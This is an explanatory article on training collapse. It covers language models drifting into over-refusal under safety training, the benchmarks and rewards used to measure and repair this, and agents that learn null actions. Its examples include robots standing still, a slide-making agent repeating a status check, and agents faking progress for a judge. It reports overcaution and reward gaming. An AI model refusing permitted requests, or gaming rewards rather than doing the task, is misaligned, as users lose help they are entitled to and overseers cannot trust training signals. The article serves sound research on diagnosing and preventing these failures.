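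The reward depends only on the answer, so "I'm sorry" gets a reward of 1 whatever the prompt was. A blank reply also gets 1, as does answering a question about Molotov cocktails by remarking that cocktails are sweet. A thoughtful refusal that explains the danger gets the same reward. Under GRPO, a group of eight such answers is degenerate because their rewards are all equal, so the reward does nothing to keep the model writing thoughtful refusals.

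Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, has the same weakness. If every example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, a model that refuses regardless of the request can fit the data almost as well as one whose answers depend on it.

In their early runs, Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts. The reward quickly levelled off, and response length dropped sharply. The model's learned ability to reason before answering deteriorated as it defaulted to refusing. It also refused harmless and ambiguous requests, although training would have looked successful from the reward alone.

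### Adding prompts that deserve an answer

The repair, which Kim and colleagues call TARS, adds prompts on which a refusal loses reward. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B lightly on harmful prompts with reasoning copied from a larger model. They then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts, a mix of harmful prompts, ordinary instructions, and ambiguous prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. The safety reward applied only to the harmful prompts. For the others, a separate reward model scored the answer's helpfulness between 0 and 1.

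A model that refuses every prompt loses less reward as the share of harmful prompts, h, rises. Suppose refusing a harmful prompt scores 1, answering a harmless one helpfully scores 0.7, and refusing a harmless one scores 0.1. A model that refuses only harmful prompts then averages h + 0.7(1 − h), while one that refuses everything averages h + 0.1(1 − h). The gap is 0.6(1 − h), which is 0.30 when half the prompts are harmful and only 0.06 when nine in ten are.

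A real model also makes mistakes on harmful prompts. If it averages 0.93 on them, it scores 0.907 overall at h = 0.9, slightly below the 0.910 for refusing everything. At h = 0.5, the same model scores 0.815 and constant refusal scores 0.55.

Kim and colleagues trained models on sets of prompts that were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% harmful. A higher share of harmful prompts made the models safer against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, but it also increased refusals and shortened the models' reasoning. Including ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the models less safe.

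The model trained with equal shares still adjusted its output to the request. On a benchmark of risky requests, it averaged 290 tokens of reasoning and 165 tokens of answer for hate speech, compared with 457 and 609 for questions that call for a qualified adviser.

Kim and colleagues got about as good a trade-off between safety and refusals without separate rewards, by using the helpfulness model to score answers to harmful prompts too. However, the trade-off covered a narrower range. Heavier fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also narrowed the range, because it made the model's answers less varied and left less to explore. For the same reason, harmless prompts are much less useful once the model refuses them every time.

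In supervised training on the same mixtures, by contrast, changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on safety. Supervised training also gave a worse trade-off than TARS. All of these comparisons used one small model.

### How refusal spreads in supervised training

Supervised training can produce over-refusal even when the data includes thousands of harmless examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which rarely refuse anything. The training data contained harmful requests paired with refusals, and about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset paired with answers. The table shows how often the Llama model refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. The last column is for a repair described below.

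| Llama 3 | Before | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused: general requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: harmless requests that sound harmful (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Complied: harmful requests, average of three tests | 83.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

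With the Alpaca examples, the model refused nearly all mathematics problems but answered 43% of the general requests. Qwen2.5 refused 30% of the mathematics problems and 74% of the database queries.

Xue and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless requests to refusal triggers, harmless wording that the model has learned to associate with refusing. In one training example, a user asks for help to create a fake testimonial video. The refusal teaches the model to refuse fraud, but the request also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", so the model can learn to refuse in response to those as well.

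To test this, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from the training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. Before training, the Llama model refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 96% when GPT-4o reworded them loosely enough to lose some of the original details. When harmless examples made up most of the loss, it refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests and 45% of the reworded ones. Refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training data, as would be expected if the model relied on learned cues. In a related experiment with Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than those it answered.

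To address this cause, Xue and colleagues generated 248 harmless examples from the cleaned-up requests, paired them with helpful answers and used them in place of the 22,000 Alpaca examples. Refusals of mathematics problems almost disappeared, but compliance with harmful requests rose slightly. They say that refusals fell below their level before training, but their results show refusals at or above that level on every test.

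*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to explain why refusals spread to harmless prompts. Training a model to refuse a harmful prompt x also changes the probability that it refuses any other prompt x′. The change is roughly proportional to K(x′, x), which measures how similar the gradients of the model's outputs are for the two prompts. If x asks how to kill a person and x′ asks how to kill (stop) a Python process, the gradients may be similar enough for the refusal to carry over. Lu and colleagues found that the similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them stayed high throughout ordinary fine-tuning.

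The training set had 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. After training on this set, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Lu and colleagues also added up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For an ordinary prompt about what happens when a hurricane forms, this total rose to about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, although the model's responses remained good. It also rose sharply across 300 ordinary prompts. Tracking this total can reveal a drift towards refusal before refusals appear in the model's sampled answers. The exact level is less reliable, because the list includes openings such as "No," that can also begin a proper answer.

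Before the usual fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues added a training stage that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts away from those of harmless prompts that sound similar. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 71%, while safety fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding the same harmless prompts to the ordinary fine-tuning data raised the share only to 53%. The extra stage also reduced response quality. In head-to-head comparisons, a language-model judge preferred the new model to the ordinarily fine-tuned one 46% of the time.

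Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge share much of their internal representation, so safety training might also make a model quicker to say that it doesn't know.

### Testing for over-refusal

XSTest and OR-Bench are two widely used tests of over-refusal. XSTest (2023) has 250 safe prompts that people wrote by hand and experts checked. The safe prompts contain words or topics that usually appear in harmful requests. It also includes truly harmful prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (2024) is larger, and language models produce its prompts. One model writes harmful prompts and rewrites them so that they only sound harmful, and other models filter the results. Lu and colleagues used 1,319 of the OR-Bench prompts.

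These prompts are meant to be tricky, so a model will probably refuse them much more often than it refuses everyday requests. They can also fail to distinguish a cautious model from a collapsed one. After training with the Alpaca examples, Xue and colleagues' two models both refused more than 99% of OR-Bench prompts, but one refused nearly all mathematics problems while the other answered most of them. A test set therefore also needs some plainly ordinary requests.

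The simplest way to score refusals is to search the replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Xue et al. and Lu et al. both used phrase filters. Others use a language model or a trained classifier as the judge. The choice matters when the constant output isn't a conventional refusal. Kim et al. retrained a Mistral model with a defence called circuit breaking, and it learned to answer harmless requests with gibberish. Their judge gave it a high refusal rate, but a phrase filter would probably have counted the gibberish as compliance. A phrase filter would also count a blank reply as compliance.

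### Why safety and refusals have to be logged together

Tracking only how a model responds to harmful requests can hide a rise in refusals of harmless ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. They used about 40,000 such requests, each paired with a refusal generated by the model itself, and no harmless examples. After four passes through the data, refusals of these requests had risen from 9% to 85%, and the share of unsafe responses on three general harmfulness benchmarks had fallen from 26.3% to 0.14%. But refusals of XSTest's safe prompts had also risen, from 2% to 74%.

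The table compares those two versions of the model with two constant policies and with ThinkSafe, an earlier method. López-Ávila and colleagues quote ThinkSafe's published results for the same base model, but the prompts and settings may differ.

| Model | Safe on harmful prompts | Answered on XSTest | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Complies with everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
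| Qwen3-8B before training | 73.7% | 98.0% | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| After refusal training | 99.9% | 26.0% | 62.9% | 51.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 94.4% | 98.8% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

The model that refuses everything ranks first on safety alone, and the one that refuses 74% of safe prompts ranks second. Both combined scores put the refusal-trained model below the untrained one. ThinkSafe's results suggest that most of the over-refusal was avoidable.

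A combined score can still hide which kind of error a model makes. Xue and colleagues add the average rate of complying with harmful requests to the average rate of refusing harmless ones. Their Llama model had a total of 89.95 before training, when it complied with almost everything, and 90.04 after training with Alpaca, when it refused almost everything. Plotting the two rates separately, measured at the same checkpoints, would show the switch from one error to the other.

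López-Ávila and colleagues also tested ways to reduce refusals. They added harmless prompts to the training set and penalised the model for moving away from its original predictions on the answers. After four epochs, a model trained this way refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts when the answers came from another source, and 5.2% when the model had written them itself. The self-written answers had also passed an automatic check for refusals, so the improvement may not be due to their source alone. The improvement came with a modest rise in unsafe responses.

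A more targeted fix used pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. Adding about 5,000 of the legitimate prompts to the training data cut refusals of new legitimate prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the matching manipulation prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. All of these results cover only refusals of political prompts, and every run used the same random seed.

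### Rewarding answers that are both safe and helpful

OpenAI changed the reward so that a stock refusal scores badly even on a harmful request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5. One reward model gives each reply a safety score s between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of the content policy. Another gives it a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product,

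r = h · s.

A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining why the model won't do it and offering relevant alternatives. The numbers below are invented to show how the product changes the ranking of replies.

| Request | Reply | h | s | h · s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Stock refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harmful | Refusal with relevant alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
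| Harmful | Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Stock refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harmless | Full answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

If s were the whole reward, a stock refusal would earn the maximum on both requests. Multiplying the scores gives it 0.1, while a model that fits its reply to the request earns 0.6 or 0.9. Adding the scores would give the stock refusal 1.1 on the harmful request, which is more than the 0.9 for full instructions and more than half of the maximum.

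The best reply to a harmful request now depends on what the user asked, because alternatives must be relevant to earn a high helpfulness score h. This protection depends on the quality of the helpfulness grader. If the grader rewarded vague advice that fits any request, the model could learn to attach the same advice to every refusal.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches by training two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The models differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse or comply depending on the request, and the other learned safe completions. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies per prompt. An automated grader rated the helpfulness of the safe replies from 1 for a flat refusal to 4 for a full answer.

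Safe-completion training raised helpfulness by more than one point on malicious prompts and by a small but significant amount on the others. Safety improved on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and stayed about the same overall on benign and malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illicit activities, but Yuan and colleagues suggest the additional failures were mostly minor.

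Human judges broadly agreed with the automated grader on replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time. The judges did not see OpenAI's content policy, so the safe-completion model's advantage doesn't depend on grading the models by the rules OpenAI trained them on.

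Only the gains on benign prompts bear on over-refusal, and they were small. Neither model had collapsed, so the experiment also can't show whether the product reward would prevent a collapse, though the arithmetic gives good reason to expect it would help.

### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

Kim and Kumar, who both worked on TARS, have since tried to reduce over-refusal by changing what a model does before it answers. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), they argue that a model's reasoning about safety often just confirms a decision it would have made anyway. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models rarely considered harmful possibilities in their reasoning. When the models did, their answers also tended to be more harmful.

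Kim and Kumar therefore rewarded the model for exploring a harmful interpretation and then giving a safe answer. For a harmful prompt, let m(z) be the moderation tool's highest score for the reasoning z, and m(y) its highest score for the answer y. The two rewards are

r_reasoning = min(m(z), 0.3) and r_answer = 1 − m(y).

The cap of 0.3 stops the model from earning more by making its reasoning ever more harmful.

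Adding these rewards together and applying the sum to the whole output did not work. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Leaving out samples whose answers were already fully safe made harmful reasoning less common. The version that worked gave the reasoning and the answer separate advantages, so that each reward affected only its own part of the text.

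The resulting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance. A model trained with a reward for the final answer alone scored 0.892, and a 7-billion-parameter version of TARS scored 0.909. The measure is the quadratic mean, √((S² + C²)/2), where S is the share of attacks the model resists and C is the share of harmless prompts it answers. The measure is lenient, since a model that refuses everything scores 0.71. Based on the figures in the earlier table, the Qwen3-8B model that refused 74% of safe prompts would score 0.73, far below Kim and Kumar's scores.

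Besides using competing rewards, Kim and Kumar guarded against constant refusal by keeping harmless prompts in the training set. Their method deliberately puts harmful material into the model's reasoning. In one example, the model works through the steps of a blackmail scheme before refusing to help. A product that displays its model's reasoning would need to hide or filter such passages.

### Over-refusal in released models

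Total refusal is easy to notice before release, because the model would refuse even a greeting. Users instead encounter partial over-refusal, which varies with the subject and the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary caveats. The comparison used deliberately difficult prompts, so it doesn't show how often either model does this in ordinary use.

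Newer models don't always refuse fewer harmless requests. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. For the larger Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Some refusals come from separate classifiers that block a request or reply regardless of what the model would have said. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded a refusal rate of nearly 100% for Claude Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks. Fable 5's output was almost constant in biology and cybersecurity, but added safeguards are a more likely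 cause than a collapse in training. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still block some harmless uses.

Retraining the model would not remove refusals caused by the safeguard classifiers. Running the same prompts with the classifiers switched off shows whether the model or the classifiers caused the refusals. OpenAI tested Astra's own behaviour this way.

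## Agents that learn to do nothing

An agent acts over many steps, so even if it never refuses a task, it can be as useless as a chatbot that refuses every request. It might wait until time runs out, repeat some other action that does nothing, or end the episode on the first step. Small rewards and penalties on each step can teach it to behave this way.

### When waiting or giving up scores best

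Suppose a robot has to reach a goal 20 steps away. Reaching it earns 10 points and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 100 steps. Each step the robot walks subtracts 0.1 points for energy use. The designer also adds n points at every step, whether or not the robot moves. This is a survival bonus for staying upright if n is positive, or a step penalty meant to hurry the robot along if n is negative. Falling over on the first step ends the episode with a score of 0.

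Standing still for the whole episode earns 100n. Walking to the goal earns 10 − 2 + 20n, or 8 + 20n. Standing still is therefore the best policy when n is above 0.1, falling over at once is best when n is below −0.4, and walking is best only between those values.

The range is much narrower for a robot that is still learning. The last column below is for a beginner that reaches the goal in 30% of attempts and otherwise falls on the 20th step. It earns 1 + 20n on average.

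| Points per step (n) | Fall at once | Stand still | Walk, competent | Walk, beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| +0.05 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −10 | 6 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −50 | −2 | −9 |

For the beginner, standing is better than walking when n is above 0.0125, and falling is better when n is below −0.05. A step penalty of 0.1 would leave a competent robot walking but could teach a beginner to fall over. With n at 0, walking stops being worthwhile when the energy penalty per step exceeds 0.5 for the competent robot or 0.15 for the beginner.

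### Survival bonuses and energy costs in walking robots

Many walking benchmarks have no goal that ends the episode, so a robot that walks without falling collects the same survival bonus as one that stands still. A larger bonus cannot make standing still better than perfect walking, but it increases the reward lost in a fall. Suppose walking earns 1.5 points per step on top of a bonus b, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A learner that falls after k steps earns k(b + 1.5), while one that stands still earns 1,000b. Trying to walk earns more than standing still only if the learner stays up for more than 400 steps when b is 1, or 769 steps when b is 5.

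In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker. They trained each version ten times and left the bonus out of the test scores. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With a bonus of 5, the walker learned to balance and never took a step. With no bonus, it fell forward, because a basic walking gait was too hard to discover.

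The choice of actions can make standing still even easier to learn. In experiments by Reda and colleagues, the policy chose target angles for the joints, and a simple controller moved the joints towards them. A fixed set of angles is enough to hold a standing pose, so a policy with a constant output collected the survival bonus. They avoided this by starting the walker in more varied poses for its first 180,000 interactions, then returning to the usual starting pose.

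Energy penalties can have the same effect, though sometimes only for a while. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot to walk at a target speed. Leaving out small penalties for turning and for moving sideways, the reward per step was

20·v_target − 20·|v − v_target| − 0.04·P,

where v is the forward speed and P is the power used by the motors. The first term is the survival bonus. A robot that stands still uses almost no power, and the first two terms cancel, so it scores about 0.

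At speeds up to the target, the reward simplifies to v(20 − 0.04E), where E is the energy used per metre. Walking therefore scores higher than standing only if it uses less than 500 units of energy per metre. The finished gaits used 31 to 91, well below that limit if the published figures are in the same units as the penalty. For the least efficient of these gaits, the weight on energy would have to rise from 0.04 to about 0.22 before standing scored higher. A beginner that thrashes its legs or drifts backwards could easily score below 0.

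The robot first learned to stand still, around epoch 500 of 15,000, and later began to walk. Fu and colleagues kept a minimum amount of randomness in its actions throughout training, which may have helped it move from standing to walking. Removing the energy penalty was a poor alternative, because the robot then learned a rapid tapping motion that could burn out real motors.

Discounting can also lead an agent to wait. Most reinforcement learning multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues gave a four-legged robot six seconds to reach a target. They rewarded its position only in the last second but penalized effort throughout. The robot could set off late and get the same final reward if it still arrived in time, and later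 penalties counted for less, so it learned to wait and then sprint.

Suppose the walk takes 50 steps, each with a penalty of 0.1, and γ is 0.99. The total discounted penalty is 3.95 if the agent sets off at once, but only 0.53 if it waits 200 steps first. Adding a penalty of more than about 0.04 for each step spent waiting would remove the advantage of delay. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty like this whenever the robot was moving slower than 0.1 metres per second and was more than half a metre from the target.

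### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. A survival bonus is one example. Badly chosen shaping can change which policy is best. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

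Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these extras is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

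Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The last term also vanishes, because the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, and in a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains this same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for improving its state, so a boat that circles back to the same place or a robot that stands still gains nothing overall from it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking robots, contrasts this with direct shaping, which rewards the agent for how good its current state is. A survival bonus is direct shaping, so a standing robot receives it again at every step.

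Potential-based shaping cannot repair a reward that already favours inaction. In the worked example with n at −0.5, falling over earns 0, walking earns −2 and standing earns −50. Without discounting, a potential of −5 at the start adds 5 to each total, giving 5, 3 and −45, so falling over is still the best policy. To change the order, the designer has to change the original reward or add another form of shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

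The guarantee also doesn't cover how long learning takes. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the shaping reward has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates. The potential is therefore only a first guess at how good each state is. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

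Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found a practical example in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. They trained agents with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, modified using several existing methods that stop such a bonus from changing the best policy. None of these agents did better than one trained on the unmodified bonus.

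### A slide-making agent that only checked its slides

Language-model agents can also learn null actions when they receive a small reward for each step. *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to make business presentations. The agent had up to 35 turns and 14 tools, for tasks such as searching the web, creating a slide and finishing the presentation. The reward for each turn was the change in the presentation's quality score, which ranged from 0 to 1, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finishing successfully earned 0.1.

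One tool, review_deck, reported on the state of the presentation. It always counted as a success, even if there were no slides to review.

At step 200, the agent completed 46 of 48 presentations with an average quality of 0.724, compared with 34 and 0.544 for the untrained model. By step 300, it took two useful actions and then called review_deck for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1,000, it called review_deck on all 35 turns and made no slides, earning 0.01 points per turn for a total of 0.35. The average training reward rose during most of this decline.

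| Training steps | Average reward | Highest reward | Presentations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −0.750 | |
| 100–149 | −0.933 | −0.625 | |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −0.250 | |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | −0.188 | 46 of 48 (step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.063 | |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | 0.000 | 0 of 48 (step 300) |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | 0.000 | |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0.000 | 0 of 48 (step 1,000) |

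In Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's step reward, the change in quality is potential-based shaping because it adds up to the final quality minus the starting quality. They describe the whole step reward this way, but the 0.01 for a successful call doesn't qualify because the agent can collect it on every turn.

Even so, training moved the agent to repeating the status check from a policy that scored higher on full episodes under the environment's reward. The agent at step 200 used about 22 turns per presentation, so a typical episode would have earned roughly 0.72 for quality, 0.22 for successful calls and 0.1 for finishing. That total is about three times the 0.35 for checking an empty presentation.

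The penalties used in training are a likely reason. The GRPO reward was −2 for output that the software could not parse and −1 for a failed tool call, much harsher than the environment's −0.02. Suppose a successful call to create a slide raises quality by 0.1, and such calls fail with probability f. The average reward for trying to create a slide is then 0.11(1 − f) − f, compared with 0.01 for a status check, so trying to create a slide yields more reward only if f is below about 9%. With a failure penalty of 0.02, the limit would be about 77%.

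Removing the 0.01 bonus would barely change the 9% limit, so the bonus alone probably did not cause the collapse. The training log is consistent with this, because the highest reward during the collapse was 0.000, which the researchers attribute to successful status checks.

This run also used groups of only two samples, so whenever their rewards differed, the advantages were +1 and −1, however large the gap. When one sample tries to create a slide and the other checks the status, slide creation becomes more likely only if it succeeds more than half the time. The average reward of about −0.95 early in training suggests that roughly half or more of all calls were failing. Once both samples were status checks, the group was degenerate, and this run had no KL anchor to pull the model back.

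The researchers first took the wide spread of rewards at step 300 as a sign of varied, healthy behaviour. When they tested that checkpoint, they found the spread came from remnants of the original model's behaviour. If they had chosen checkpoints by completed presentations instead of training reward, they would have kept step 200.

### Leaving the first answer unchanged

An agent can also learn to do nothing in the second step of a two-step task. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to answer a problem, look for mistakes and answer again. Instead, models learned to give a good first answer and repeat it.

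The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on 500 mathematics problems. The last two columns give the share of problems where the second attempt corrected a wrong answer and the share where it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Supervised, wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
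| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

As intended, the pairs of right answers stopped the model from making correct answers wrong, but the model also stopped fixing wrong ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve the problem, even though it rewarded only the second attempt. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon learned to keep its first answer most of the time. On the training problems, a model that answers correctly the first time and changes nothing can get as much reward as one that corrects its mistakes, although only learning to correct mistakes helps with new problems.

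Kumar and colleagues designed a method called SCoRe to separate the two strategies. Its first stage rewards the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's. Because the model cannot raise its reward by improving its first answer, it has to learn to give a better answer on the second attempt.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is 0 for repeating an answer, α for correcting a wrong answer, and −α for changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

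The bonus has the form of a difference in potentials, but it is not potential-based shaping, because nothing cancels the terms at the start and end of the episode. This is deliberate, since shaping that preserved the ranking of policies could not have broken the tie. However, two correct answers earn a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 1 + α, which is more when α is above 1, as the researchers recommend. A model trained on the total could therefore learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

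Both parts of the method seem to help. Accuracy rose from the first attempt to the second by 4.4 percentage points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. On 500 problems, those are net gains of 22, 11 and 13 correct answers, so the evidence for each part separately is modest. On a set of programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, while the untrained model improved by only 3 points.

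### Choosing among the repairs

The most direct fix is to penalize actions that change nothing. For the slide-making agent, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam suggest a penalty, or a diminishing reward, for using tools that only report status, but they did not test it. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested such penalties on agents that fix software. A language-model judge also rewarded those agents for each completed stage of a task, and they had learned to earn that reward by performing the steps without making real progress.

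A program checked every step for empty gestures, such as:

- running the same command three times in a row
- running a command that does nothing or only sleeps
- printing a fixed message
- rerunning a command when nothing had changed since the last run.

Such steps each scored −1 or less, and avoiding them earned no bonus that an agent could exploit. The program's penalties and the judge's rewards applied only to groups where no attempts succeeded or at least three-quarters did, because an agent can learn little in those groups from success or failure alone.

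After 30 training steps, the agent trained with the penalties solved 56.0% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 49.4% for one trained without them. Wang and colleagues saw almost no repeated commands when they used the penalties, but training without them made repeated commands 66.8% more common than in the original model.

Rules like these catch only the patterns on the list, so they would miss an agent that reads a different irrelevant file each turn. They can also penalise useful behaviour, such as sleeping while another program finishes. If giving up carries no penalty, penalising waiting can teach an agent to give up, as the step penalty did in the worked example. For the slide-making agent, a smaller penalty for failed calls would probably be safer than a large penalty for status checks.

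Another approach is to give credit only when the state of the task improves. The agent then gets nothing for status checks, and if the credit is the difference in quality, it also gains nothing by making a change and undoing it. A fixed reward for every change would bring the loops back. However, some necessary steps do not improve anything immediately. A web search does not change the slides, so the agent gets no credit for it until it uses the results.

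Penalties for waiting work best where it is easy to tell waiting from progress. Rudin and colleagues could measure the robot's speed and its distance from the target. Their rule would still not penalise a robot that walked in circles at 0.2 metres per second, because the rule depends on speed and not direction. They also rewarded movement towards the target early in training, then removed that reward once the task reward had reached half its maximum.

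Changing the starting policy is the better fix when an agent gets stuck on the null action before it can reach a better policy. The first stage of SCoRe does this, as do the varied starting poses for the two-legged walker. Fu and colleagues had a related problem when they trained one policy for a range of speeds and it learned only two of the three efficient gaits. It learned all three when they first trained it to imitate separate policies that had already mastered them.

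If the null action is the best policy under the reward, a better start only delays the collapse. Adding a penalty late can still help, as with the self-driving car's collision penalty. In the worked example, a step penalty of 0.1 makes falling over the best choice for a robot that reaches the goal 30% of the time, but walking is better once it succeeds more than 40% of the time.

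## Measuring whether outputs depend on inputs

The average reward rose while the slide-making agent stopped making slides and language models stopped answering questions they knew the answers to. Detecting this kind of collapse requires a measurement separate from the reward. The most direct method is to run the system on a fixed set of varied inputs throughout training and check how much its outputs differ from one input to another.

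### Building a probe set

A probe set is a fixed set of inputs, kept out of training, for which the model's outputs are recorded at regular steps. Because the inputs never change, any change in the outputs comes from the model. The machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy recommends plotting predictions on one fixed test batch during training, and the library timeseriesai has a built-in plot based on that advice.

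A random sample makes a poor probe set when one class is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a random sample of 200 would include about two ill patients. A set of 100 ill and 100 healthy patients measures recall on each class to within about ten percentage points. If there are several kinds of rare case, each kind needs a few dozen examples. Overrepresenting the rare class changes the base rate, so recall on each class still applies to the whole population, but accuracy and precision don't.

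For a chatbot, the set of inputs could combine harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and ordinary requests. For an agent, it could contain starting situations that call for different first actions.

Matched pairs, which are similar inputs that need different outputs, make the set more sensitive. For example, two scans might differ only in a small tumour. For chatbots, XSTest's safe and harmful prompts can be used as pairs. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) extends the idea to groups of similar inputs and counts a group as correct only if the model gets every member right. A constant output scores 0% on this measure because it gets exactly one member of each pair right, while independent coin flips score 25%. Both would have an ordinary accuracy of 50%.

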